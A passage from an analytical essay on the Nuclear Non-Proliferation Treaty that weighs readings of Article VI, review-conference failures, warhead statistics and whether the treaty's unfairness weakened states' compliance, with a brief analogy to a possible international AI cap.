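The International Court of Justice (1996) gave the strictest reading of Article VI, describing it as "an obligation to achieve a precise result". The UN General Assembly had asked the court whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven on part of the answer, but all fourteen agreed that states must pursue "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. Most non-aligned states take this view. They see disarmament as the nuclear powers' side of the bargain,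 and they have already done their own part by giving up the bomb.

The negotiations give this reading some support. The superpowers added a disarmament article only after other states objected to a draft without one. Britain's minister at the talks, Fred Mulley, called Article VI one of the treaty's most important provisions and warned that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last" (Harries 2015, *Disarmament as Politics*).

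In *Debating Disarmament* (Ford, 2007), Christopher Ford, then an American nonproliferation official, argues that Article VI requires only an honest effort to negotiate. He points out that the drafters knew how to write a firm duty. In Articles I and II, states undertake *not to* transfer or acquire nuclear weapons, but in Article VI they undertake to "pursue" negotiations, with no mention of concluding them. The words "at an early date" apply to ending the arms race, not to disarmament. In the preamble, states also expect to eliminate their nuclear weapons under a treaty on general disarmament, and they treat lower international tension as a way to get there.

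Ford also thinks the court overreached. Its opinion was advisory, and nobody had asked it to interpret Article VI. A government cannot conclude a negotiation alone, so even one acting in good faith would breach a duty to reach agreement whenever its rival refused to talk.

Ford has the better legal argument. India and Sweden wanted to tie the treaty to specific disarmament measures, but the superpowers refused. Even Sweden's Alva Myrdal conceded that states could hardly bind themselves in law "to arrive at agreements". But Ford's defence is stronger for one government than for all five together, since the five could end the deadlock among themselves. His standard is also hard to apply because outsiders must judge how serious a government is about negotiating, and he admits that even careful observers may disagree.

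Harries accepts much of both positions. He thinks the treaty needed a commitment to disarm because its inequality was unjust. But he also thinks most states would keep to the treaty even without progress on disarmament, because having more nuclear-armed neighbours would be worse for them. If he is right, the nuclear powers had to promise to disarm to get the treaty, but it could survive even if they broke that promise.

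### Collusion between the superpowers

Some scholars describe the NPT as a cartel, in which the United States and the Soviet Union kept other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Coe and Vaynman's *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) uses game theory to combine this view with the idea of a bargain. In their account, a few states wanted the bomb whatever others did, and the superpowers had to work together to stop them. But coercion takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers could sustain the arrangement only because most states complied willingly.

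Suppose, using invented figures, that the superpowers are able to coerce only ten states. The treaty would hold if ten states wanted the bomb but fail if thirty did. The superpowers therefore needed a treaty that most governments would accept, even if they cared only about stopping other states from getting the bomb.

Part of Coe and Vaynman's evidence is the timing of the treaty. The superpowers could have pushed for one in the 1950s, but each saw advantages in letting some of its allies get the bomb. They changed their minds after seeing how independently allies behaved once they had it. They then settled the core of the treaty in private, pressured reluctant states, and avoided helping countries that sought the bomb.

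The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation in his review of the paper for H-Diplo/ISSF's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017). He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that both superpowers wanted to stabilise Europe once each could destroy the other. The superpowers did collude, but he points out that each made exceptions when it had more pressing concerns. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's nuclear test in 1974, partly because a nuclear India might balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme for a time.

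### Warhead numbers

The world had more than 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak in the mid-1980s, according to L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026). The peak came about fifteen years after the NPT took effect, so the arms race had not ended "at an early date". *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the total at 12,187 in January 2026, more than 80 percent below the peak.

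The next table gives SIPRI's estimates (2026). Military stockpiles contain the warheads available for use, and the last column adds retired warheads that still exist.

| State | Military stockpile, January 2025 | Military stockpile, January 2026 | Total including retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 620 |
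| France | 290 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 | 510 | 510 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The five nuclear-weapon states own about 96 percent of the world's nuclear warheads. The number available for use rose by 131 in a year, mostly in Russia. The total still fell, but only because the United States and Russia were dismantling retired warheads. SIPRI expects that new warheads will soon be added faster than retired ones are dismantled.

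Ford treats the reductions as proof of American good faith. The United States dismantled more than 13,000 warheads between 1988 and 2007. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, so that Moscow could do the same, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts.

Critics reply that both countries were adapting to the end of the Cold War. Ford answers that, under the preamble, lower tension is meant to make disarmament possible, so these cuts should count. That fairly answers a charge of non-compliance, but it does not show that the NPT caused the cuts. Rivalry explains changes in the arsenals much better than the treaty does. Article VI has had the same wording since 1968, but arsenals grew while the Cold War lasted, shrank when it ended, and are now growing again as relations worsen.

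The NPT may have indirectly helped Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *Lawrence Weiler*, an interview about the making of the treaty, calls it the "bedrock" for the agreements that allowed the cuts. Two rivals can reduce their weapons more safely if they do not expect a dozen new nuclear states. If the treaty helped in this way, the credit belongs largely to the states that gave up the bomb. American officials did cite the disarmament promise in Article VI, and a 1994 Pentagon review described the cuts as making the commitment to it "tangible", but by then Washington already had strong reasons to make them.

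### What the parties promised in 1995, 2000 and 2010

The NPT originally had a 25-year term, partly because American allies objected to a permanent treaty. Harries quotes the Italian ambassador calling such a treaty an "iron corset". In 1995 Indonesia and ten other countries proposed extending the treaty for successive 25-year periods, but the United States wanted an indefinite extension and got it.

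The American negotiator Thomas Graham said in a later speech that the parties had extended the treaty "indefinitely and without conditions" (quoted in Selezneva 2025). He was right legally, because the extension stands whatever the nuclear powers do, but it was part of a political package. The parties also agreed to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, to start talks at once on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons, and to make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear arsenals. A separate resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction.

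In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. Some of these promises were specific enough to check.

| Promise | Year made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Finish a test-ban treaty by 1996 | 1995 | States finished it on time, but it is not in force; the nine holdouts include the United States, Russia and China |
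| Negotiate an end to producing nuclear material for weapons | 1995, repeated in 2000 and 2010 | No treaty |
| Bring START II, a treaty cutting long-range warheads, into force and preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | START II never took effect; the United States announced its withdrawal from the other treaty in 2001 |
| Hold a conference on the Middle East zone in 2012 | 2010 | It did not take place |
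| Report to the other parties on disarmament in 2014 | 2010 | All five nuclear-weapon states reported |

Ford argues that the thirteen steps were political statements that created no new legal duties. He is probably right, but his own government had already abandoned some of them by the time he wrote, so a further promise of this kind added little to Article VI.

Deadlines seem to have helped with the test ban and the reports, but they did not help when a state could refuse. A conference on the Middle East zone needed Israel, which is not a party to the NPT, and talks on nuclear material needed agreement from every member of the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva. India tried to block the test ban in the same body, but the ban's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, where no state had a veto.

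New START expired in February 2026. The two largest arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and no nuclear-armed states are negotiating new ones (Kimball, 2026). In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, concludes that none of the treaty's five recognized nuclear powers can credibly claim to comply with Article VI.

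Under Ford's standard, however, each of the three largest nuclear powers has a defence. Russia offered to observe the old limits for another year, and the United States did not accept. The United States proposed talks among all five, and China refused, arguing that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibilities onto others. Article VI gives no one the job of deciding which of them is acting in good faith.

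### Three failed review conferences

The parties review the treaty about every five years and adopt a final document only by consensus. They have failed to adopt one at each of the last three conferences. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives the immediate causes of the first two failures. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

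In 2026 the dispute was over Iran. The United States insisted that the draft state that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward.

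The immediate cause each time was a regional dispute. Under a consensus rule, a government can hold up a review of the whole treaty over one such dispute, so the failures do not show that the parties rejected the treaty over disarmament. The 2015 dispute did, however, concern a promise made under the NPT. The Middle East resolution was part of the 1995 package, and twenty years later the parties still could not agree on how to carry it out.

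A successful review conference does not show that the nuclear powers are disarming. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), the superpowers put aside their differences in 1985 and helped the parties reach consensus, although arsenals were close to their Cold War height. The 2000 and 2010 conferences also succeeded, but many of the promises made at them were not kept.

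The drafts of the 2026 document are more revealing than the dispute that prevented its adoption. The five nuclear-weapon states criticised one another in public but worked together to remove commitments from the text. According to the United Nations, the deleted or weakened passages included references to the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, and a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons. Criticism of expanding arsenals was also removed, as was the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean the five may keep their weapons indefinitely.

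The final draft still mentioned Article VI, but it called only for "constructive dialogue" among the five that "could facilitate future arms control discussions". The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) objects that this was weaker than the treaty, which already requires negotiations. The weaker wording is hard to reconcile even with Ford's reading, because a government honestly seeking negotiations has little reason to delete a call for them. The episode also fits the cartel theory, since five rivals cooperated to protect a privilege they share.

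At the insistence of most of the other parties, the draft kept its support for the test-ban treaty despite American opposition. It would also have set up discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' reports on their own conduct at the next conference. The United States proposed adopting the part on the review process separately, but Russia and China opposed this, so even that modest form of supervision was lost.

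### The value of a promise without a deadline

Article VI gave other governments a reason to present the treaty as temporary and a standard to cite at every review conference, but no way to enforce that standard. During the negotiations, Myrdal asked what would follow if a review found progress unsatisfactory. Sweden tried and failed to make lack of disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty.

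Courts have not settled whether the nuclear powers kept their side of the bargain. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went forward, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed those three cases without deciding whether any of the three states had broken a duty to disarm.

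The IAEA's board can find that a non-nuclear state has broken its safeguards agreement, as it did with Iran, but nobody can make a comparable finding against the United States or China under Article VI.

Until 1995, the treaty's original fixed term put some pressure on the nuclear powers to keep their promises. They knew that on a set date they would have to ask the other parties for an extension. Harries calls the term a "political pressure valve" because it made the non-nuclear states' sacrifice look conditional. Once the extension was granted, the nuclear powers had less to lose, because the other parties could no longer threaten to withhold it. China tested a nuclear weapon three days after the 1995 conference ended, and France announced in June that it would resume testing. Both signed the test ban the following year, so the promises still had some force.

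The non-nuclear states gave up leverage by agreeing to make the treaty permanent, but the loss is easy to exaggerate. Ending the treaty would have hurt them too, so a threat to do so was never very believable, and a permanent treaty gave them more confidence that their neighbours would not build the bomb. Still, they could have sought successive 25-year extensions instead. The parties would then have faced another decision in 2020, which the non-nuclear states could have used to demand specific disarmament measures in return for a long extension.

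A promise by the leaders in AI to negotiate a cap later would have the same weakness as Article VI if it came without a deadline, a measurable target and someone to judge whether they had met it. The leaders may refuse all three, as the superpowers refused to commit to specific disarmament measures in 1967. But the superpowers accepted an expiry date for the treaty as a whole. Countries that agree to limit their own AI could likewise ask for their obligations to end after a fixed period unless they vote to renew them. That period would have to be much shorter than the treaty's 25 years, because a country behind in AI that waited that long to vote might have nothing left to bargain with.

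## Whether unfairness weakened compliance with the nuclear treaty

The nuclear powers' record on disarmament angers most of the other parties to the NPT. Many diplomats and scholars expect that anger to wreck the treaty eventually, but they do not always explain how. A resentful state could stay out of the treaty, leave it, secretly break its rules, refuse stricter inspections, or refuse to help punish a state that cheats.

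Complaints about unfairness are poor evidence that it weakened compliance, because a government that wants the bomb for its security, or wants to protect a commercial secret, also has reason to talk about justice. Timing can help distinguish a motive from a justification, since a state that was working on a bomb before the treaty existed did not start because the treaty was unfair. Comparing states also helps, because when more than a hundred share a grievance and only a handful act on it, something else must distinguish that handful. If a state changes course while its grievance stays the same, the grievance is probably not the reason for the change.

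### How disarmament might affect proliferation

The linkage argument is scholars' term for the idea that disarmament by the nuclear powers helps to stop the spread of the bomb. Knopf's 2012 article *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* sorted the arguments for and against it under five headings: security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology. He summarised the results a year later in International Security's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*.

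Some of the possible links between disarmament and nonproliferation are direct. If China's bomb frightens India, China's disarmament would remove one of India's reasons for having its own. Disarmament could also reduce the prestige of nuclear weapons. In 2012 the Japanese nationalist Shintaro Ishihara complained that countries without them had an "overwhelmingly weak" voice in diplomacy, and the nuclear powers encourage that belief by keeping their weapons. Other links are indirect. For example, a government with no interest in the bomb may refuse to help enforce the treaty because the nuclear powers broke their side of it, which makes it easier for another country to cheat.

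Knopf thinks this indirect link is the most likely one, because people who feel cheated often react emotionally, even against their own interests. Harald Müller, a German scholar of arms control, makes a similar point in a comment on the Hiroshima Report (2013), citing research on fairness from experimental economics, child psychology and brain science. In one standard experiment, a player proposes how to split a sum of money with a second player, who can accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Many people reject a very small share, even though they would be better off accepting it.

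Governments face much higher stakes than these players, and how much they lose by refusing depends on what they refuse. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government would accept a loss of up to 5 to protest against an unfair rule. It would lose 2 by turning down an extra inspection agreement, but 100 by leaving the treaty, through sanctions, lost trade and newly suspicious neighbours. The government therefore turns down the inspections and stays in the treaty. If resentment matters, its effects should appear mainly where governments lose little by refusing.

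Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013) makes the fullest case that fairness matters. She argues that the treaty's inequality is tolerable only while it looks temporary. By her account, non-nuclear states signed up for a "transformation regime" that would lead to a disarmed world, and now see a "status quo regime" that the nuclear powers run for their own benefit. She rejects the charge that these complaints are a cover for bomb-making, because many governments with no weapons programme make them too. This is a good reply to that charge, but those governments may still be using the complaints to cover some other interest.

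Critics of the linkage argument usually attack its direct version. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is there a link between the nuclear postures of the nuclear weapons states and nonproliferation?* quotes Senator Jon Kyl and the former Pentagon official Richard Perle, who called it a "fashionable notion" that American and Russian cuts would lead others to abandon their nuclear plans. They doubted that such cuts would restrain the leaders of North Korea or Iran. They were probably right about those leaders, but that leaves open whether cuts would make other governments more willing to pressure them.

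Other critics fear that disarmament could cause proliferation, because allies that rely on American nuclear protection might decide they need their own weapons. Knopf replies that allies judge that protection mostly by the quality of their relationship with the United States, not by the size of its arsenal.

Knopf concludes that a visible commitment to disarmament would help nonproliferation, though probably only modestly. He reasons that neither side's arguments apply everywhere, so there must be a link in some cases. That shows a link is possible, but not how strong it is or which governments it affects.

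### Security, sanctions and American pressure

There are about as many nuclear-armed states now as thirty years ago, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea acquired some. Scheinman (2021) lists several reasons for this, including a widely shared norm against proliferation, cooperation among the major powers and American security guarantees. Robichaud's account in Asterisk describes the guarantees as a trade in which a country that wanted protection from NATO or the Soviet Union had to forgo the bomb. A government restrained by such a deal has little reason to seek the bomb just because it is disappointed with Article VI.

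Sanctions may have been more effective than they appear. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that they have failed to stop existing weapons programmes but have deterred states from starting new ones. Governments face sanctions only if the threat did not deter them, so the failures are more visible than the successes. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since. In 1976 the United States began to make military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb.

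Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once sanctions policies were in place. It also finds that a credible threat of sanctions can stop a programme already under way if the government depends on Washington and had underestimated the risk. Other changes in those years, including tighter export controls and growing membership of the NPT, may explain part of the decline. But the decline is hard to explain by unfairness, because fewer states were starting weapons programmes in 1990 than in 1970 even though the treaty was no fairer.

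In her 2022 book *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, Rebecca Davis Gibbons gives American diplomacy most of the credit for countries' nonproliferation commitments. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) discuss the book with her in *Roundtable Review 15-35*. Gibbons studied eleven decisions by Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, South Africa and Cuba on whether to join the NPT, make it permanent or accept the Additional Protocol, the stricter inspection rules of the 1990s. Countries with close ties to the United States usually needed only polite requests, while those with weaker ties needed inducements or threats. She found "little evidence" that the nuclear powers' promises to disarm had persuaded more states to join.

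Tom Sauer, one of the reviewers, counts seven cases in which American influence worked and three in which it failed. He disputes the eleventh case, Cuba, which joined the treaty in 2002, though neither his explanation nor Gibbons's involves disarmament. Gibbons thinks Cuba feared an American attack, because Washington was accusing it of making biological weapons while preparing to invade Iraq over similar charges. Sauer points out that Cuba also had energy problems and was considering nuclear power.

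Another reviewer, Michal Onderco, points out that Gibbons relied mainly on American archives. These archives show what Washington asked for more clearly than what officials in Jakarta or Cairo thought of those requests. Miller also finds more coercion in Gibbons's cases than Gibbons does. For example, the United States and Canada hinted to Japan that it might lose supplies of nuclear technology if it did not ratify the treaty.

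Fairness still mattered despite American power. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of the treaty's permanent extension in 1995, argues that the end of the Cold War allowed Washington to entrench a regime "widely considered unjust". But Tannenwald cites Cecilia Albin's finding that Arab states would not have let the extension through without a vote unless they got the resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Their grievance about Israel did not stop the extension, but avoiding a vote required this concession.

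Gibbons still wants the nuclear powers to disarm further. Miller asks why disarmament would help in future if it made little difference before. Gibbons replies that frustration has grown since the Cold War and that a weaker United States will be less able to overcome it. This forecast is plausible, but her own cases do not support it.

### Statistical studies

Most statistical work on the NPT tests whether the treaty reduces proliferation. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of thirteen such studies, six associated membership with less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

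The main difficulty is that states choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb, and all 80 join. The other 20 want it, and 10 of them join anyway. If the treaty has no effect, all 20 pursue the bomb, so 10 of the 90 members do so and all 10 of the non-members. Members look nine times as restrained although the treaty has changed nothing. (The numbers are invented.)

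Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in a 2016 article. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. They estimated that a member had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, about 83 percent lower than the 6.65 percent chance for a non-member.

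CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far, but not proof. Governments that want the bomb hide their intentions, so two countries that look alike in the data may want different things. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Researchers also have few weapons programmes to study, and historians disagree about when some began and ended, so reclassifying a few can change the findings.

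If the estimate is roughly right, the treaty restrained its members a great deal even though it was openly unequal. That counts against the claim that unfairness makes states ignore the rules. The estimate cannot show whether a fairer treaty would have restrained them more, because no such treaty has existed.

Kroenig (2016), in *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, tested the linkage argument more directly by comparing the size of the American arsenal each year from 1945 to 2011 with what other states did. He found no relationship between the size of the arsenal and whether other states explored, pursued or acquired the bomb, whether they gave others sensitive nuclear help, or how they voted on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council.

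Supporters of the linkage argument can reasonably reply that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the nuclear powers mean to keep the bomb forever, an objection Knopf had raised three years earlier. Between 1990 and 2010 the United States cut its arsenal heavily, but also refused to ratify the test ban and abandoned several of the steps it had agreed to in 2000. A measure based on warhead numbers records only the cuts. Security Council votes are a narrow measure too, because only fifteen states sit on the council at a time. Kroenig's result is therefore strong evidence that cuts alone do not increase cooperation, but weaker evidence about disarmament more broadly.

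Jeffrey Kaplow (2022) argues in *Signing Away the Bomb* that each state is willing to comply with the treaty as long as others do, but can't be sure whether they are. As years pass with few violations, states grow more confident that others are complying and become more likely to comply themselves. Evidence of widespread cheating would make them less likely to comply. He supports this with data on weapons programmes by NPT members and with Japan's repeated debates about building a bomb.

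By this account, a government should worry far more about a neighbour's secret nuclear programme than about a broken American promise to disarm. One weakness of the account is that the treaty's record improved in the same decades that American sanctions became more credible and the Cold War ended, so their effects are hard to separate.

States' willingness to strengthen the treaty is harder to measure, because nearly all of them belong to it. Kaplow (2015) proposed scoring each state on its whole pattern of memberships in nonproliferation agreements, to distinguish enthusiastic members from reluctant ones. A study could test whether these scores rise after the nuclear powers take a step towards disarmament, but his paper instead examined which states get punished for violations.

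Two recent surveys address related questions. Peace Research Center Prague's *Can nuclear deterrence and disarmament go hand in hand?* reports a survey of 27,250 people in 24 countries, who tended to value both deterrence and disarmament. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports an experiment with 1,219 Americans, in which their own government's criticism of a ban on nuclear weapons made people more opposed to the ban. Neither survey asked whether people would support tougher inspections or sanctions if the nuclear powers disarmed. A survey experiment in Brazil or Egypt could ask this, preferably of officials.

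### Joining and leaving

Many governments initially attacked the NPT as unfair. According to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*, Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Argentina still joined in 1995. All four states that voted against the text in 1968 have also joined, as have Brazil and France, which abstained. The only states outside the treaty today are India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

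India is the best case for the claim that unfairness keeps states out of the treaty. It has said it will sign only when the nuclear powers firmly commit to eliminating their weapons on a timetable. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, gave the best-known version of this argument in "Against Nuclear Apartheid", published in *Foreign Affairs* a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. He objected that the nuclear powers and their allies relied on the bomb for their own security, left India without similar protection, and then made their privilege permanent in 1995. He saw no reason why deterrence would work for them but not for India.

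The timing suggests that India wanted the bomb mainly for security, rather than because it resented the treaty. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and Indian scientists began work on a nuclear explosive soon afterwards, before the treaty existed. Just after the first of India's 1998 tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton, in a letter that soon leaked, that threats from China and Pakistan had led India to test.

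Unfairness does more to explain why India stayed out of the NPT. India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the same rules for every member, and then declared and destroyed its own stockpile. The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons matter less to India's security and because China and Pakistan joined that convention too. Under the NPT, India would have had to disarm while China, a rival it feared and one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, did not. The unfair rule was therefore also dangerous for India, and evidence about India's motives cannot fully separate the two concerns.

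South Africa built six warheads, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union still had tens of thousands. The treaty had become no fairer, but South Africa's situation had changed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the white government was preparing to give up power and wanted to end the country's isolation.

North Korea is the only state that has withdrawn from the treaty. It joined in 1985, and in 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection, North Korea announced that it was leaving, and accused the agency of bias and the United States of rehearsing an invasion. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993 but completed it in 2003, after the United States accused it of running a secret enrichment programme. It tested its first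 bomb in 2006. North Korea had thus been hiding material before it complained of unfair treatment, and its complaint concerned inspections of its own sites and American threats, not Article VI.

The angriest governments have expressed their anger through another treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every country that joins. It took effect in 2021 and now has more than seventy members, none of which has nuclear weapons. Frustration with Article VI was a leading motive, and it looks sincere, since these governments accepted a public quarrel with the United States, Britain and France over it.

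Many non-nuclear states expressed their frustration with the NPT by renouncing the bomb a second time, in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They describe the new treaty as complementary to the NPT, and it requires them to keep at least the safeguards they already have. Sauer and Joelien Pretorius have argued that states should leave the NPT in protest, because their membership lends legitimacy to the five nuclear powers. Gibbons replies that a state that left would lose its assurance that its neighbours are not building the bomb. So far no government has taken Sauer and Pretorius's advice.

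States' responses to the ban also hint at whose complaints are most sincere. Egypt and Iran, two of the loudest critics of nuclear inequality, voted for the text in 2017 but did not sign it when it opened for signature two months later.

### Breaking the rules

Even in the treaty's worst years, only about six members were secretly seeking the bomb at the same time, while well over a hundred shared the complaint about disarmament. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, no state has built nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The states that tried, such as Iraq, Libya and Syria, had authoritarian governments and dangerous enemies.

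Iran talks more about unfairness than the others did. In 2010 its ambassador to the IAEA denounced a plan for an international bank of reactor fuel as "nuclear apartheid", because it might weaken a country's right to make its own fuel. Iran can also point to Israel, which has the bomb, never joined the treaty and faces no sanctions for it. But Iran began its secret enrichment work during its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when Iraq was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops and pursuing a nuclear bomb.

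Between 2003 and 2021, Iran's complaint about unequal treatment stayed the same, but its acceptance of inspections varied with its dealings with Western governments and how much it stood to gain. Iran signed the Additional Protocol, which expands inspections, in 2003, after the exposure of its enrichment plant, and applied it voluntarily until the IAEA referred the country to the Security Council in 2006. It resumed applying the protocol in January 2016 under a deal that lifted sanctions, and stopped in February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored the sanctions.

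In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began attacking Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States also attacked them that month. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July. The United States attacked again in early 2026 (see the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's statement of 28 February). Iran was still a party to the treaty when the review conference met that spring.

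The attacks gave Iran a much stronger grievance. A nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty had bombed sites under international safeguards, and the treaty's parties could not agree even to condemn the attacks. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years?* (2026) warns that some states without nuclear weapons may now question whether nonproliferation is best for their security.

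That worry is mostly about safety. North Korea left the treaty, built the bomb and has not suffered such an attack, while Iran stayed in and was bombed twice. A frightened government could conclude that it would be safer with a bomb than in the treaty, even if it didn't care about fairness. If Iran now builds a weapon, it will surely cite the injustice of the attacks, but fear of a third one would be the simpler explanation. The other parties have reacted calmly so far. Kimball found that rhetorical support for the NPT was still strong at the conference, though a few months is too short to judge what governments will do.

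### Refusing stricter inspections

Because the Additional Protocol is voluntary, resentment should be easiest to see in how states respond to it. Tannenwald argues that states withhold this kind of cooperation because they think new measures are unfair rather than ineffective. She quotes a Brazilian delegate who told a meeting of the parties that they should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the obligations of nuclear and non-nuclear states. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to the NPT until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming.

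Brazil has other reasons to refuse more inspections. It enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, and in 2004 it partly screened them from inspectors' view, saying it was protecting its technology. It is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, and navies prefer to keep information about submarine fuel from foreigners. Brazil already has a joint inspection agency with Argentina, its old rival, so more inspections would do little for its security.

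The nuclear powers have never met Brazil's condition, so no one knows what Brazil would do if they did. But Brazil has been consistent in its position, has put the condition in writing, and has no known weapons programme to hide. Unfairness was probably a real motive, alongside the commercial and military ones.

Egypt's complaint is mainly about Israel. Egypt renounced nuclear weapons, and in 1995 it helped persuade other Arab and non-aligned states to accept the treaty's permanent extension in return for a resolution on the Middle East that nobody has carried out. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said that Egyptians felt "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized". In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in protest. Egypt has also refused the Additional Protocol despite American pressure, which is one of the three failures among Gibbons's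 cases.

Egypt's sense of injustice looks genuine, but withholding its signature from the protocol is also good bargaining. Egypt can do very little to Israel directly, and the signature is one of the few things Washington wants from it. American and Russian disarmament would probably not change Egypt's position unless Israel gave up its weapons too.

Allies can feel the same resentment. In 2013 South Korea and the United States postponed the deadline for a new nuclear agreement because South Korea wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and the United States refused to allow it. Japan was allowed to do both. The head of a research institute in Seoul called the refusal "just unfair", and a leading newspaper called the American negotiator the "non-proliferation Taliban". South Korea also had a commercial interest, since it hoped to become a global nuclear supplier. It resented being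 treated worse than Japan much more than it resented the privileges of the five nuclear powers.

An exception for one country can also make others less cooperative. In 2008 the United States persuaded other nuclear exporters to grant India a waiver allowing civilian nuclear trade, although India had the bomb and had never joined the NPT. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. It then announced that it would block talks on a treaty to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. Its delegate blamed the "discriminatory waiver", which he said would widen India's lead in such material. Pakistan had reason to block the talks anyway, because it had less material than India and a halt in production would have left it permanently behind. The waiver gave it a better excuse and perhaps a stronger motive.

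Most states that share these grievances still accept stricter inspections. Indonesia led the 1995 campaign for firmer disarmament commitments but later adopted the Additional Protocol, as did South Africa and Cuba. The number of members kept rising in the 2000s, while the United States was abandoning the promises it made in 2000. So unfairness alone cannot explain which states refuse stricter inspections. It seems to matter most when a government also has something to protect or bargain for.

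Unfairness has had more effect on the rules as a whole. Because the parties decide by consensus, a few determined objectors have been able to keep the Additional Protocol voluntary for almost thirty years. Tannenwald reports that non-aligned states have also resisted tighter rules on leaving the treaty. Those rules would have addressed the loophole North Korea used.

### Punishing states that cheat

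Tannenwald thinks resentment has also weakened enforcement, because non-nuclear states do not care enough about violations by Iran and North Korea. The Security Council's votes on sanctions against Iran give this view only limited support.

| Sanctions resolution on Iran | In favour | Not in favour |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | 15 | None |
| March 2007 | 15 | None |
| March 2008 | 14 | Indonesia abstained |
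| June 2010 | 12 | Brazil and Turkey voted against; Lebanon abstained |

Security Council support for sanctions on Iran was stronger when disarmament had stalled than when it was advancing. If disarmament made states readier to enforce the treaty, the reverse should have been true. The 2005 review conference collapsed, partly because the United States refused to reaffirm the disarmament steps of 2000. Yet the sanctions votes of 2006 and 2007 were both unanimous, with Indonesia and South Africa voting in favour in March 2007. Brazil and Turkey voted against sanctions in June 2010, after President Obama had called for a world without nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia had signed New START, and the treaty's parties had just agreed on a final document.

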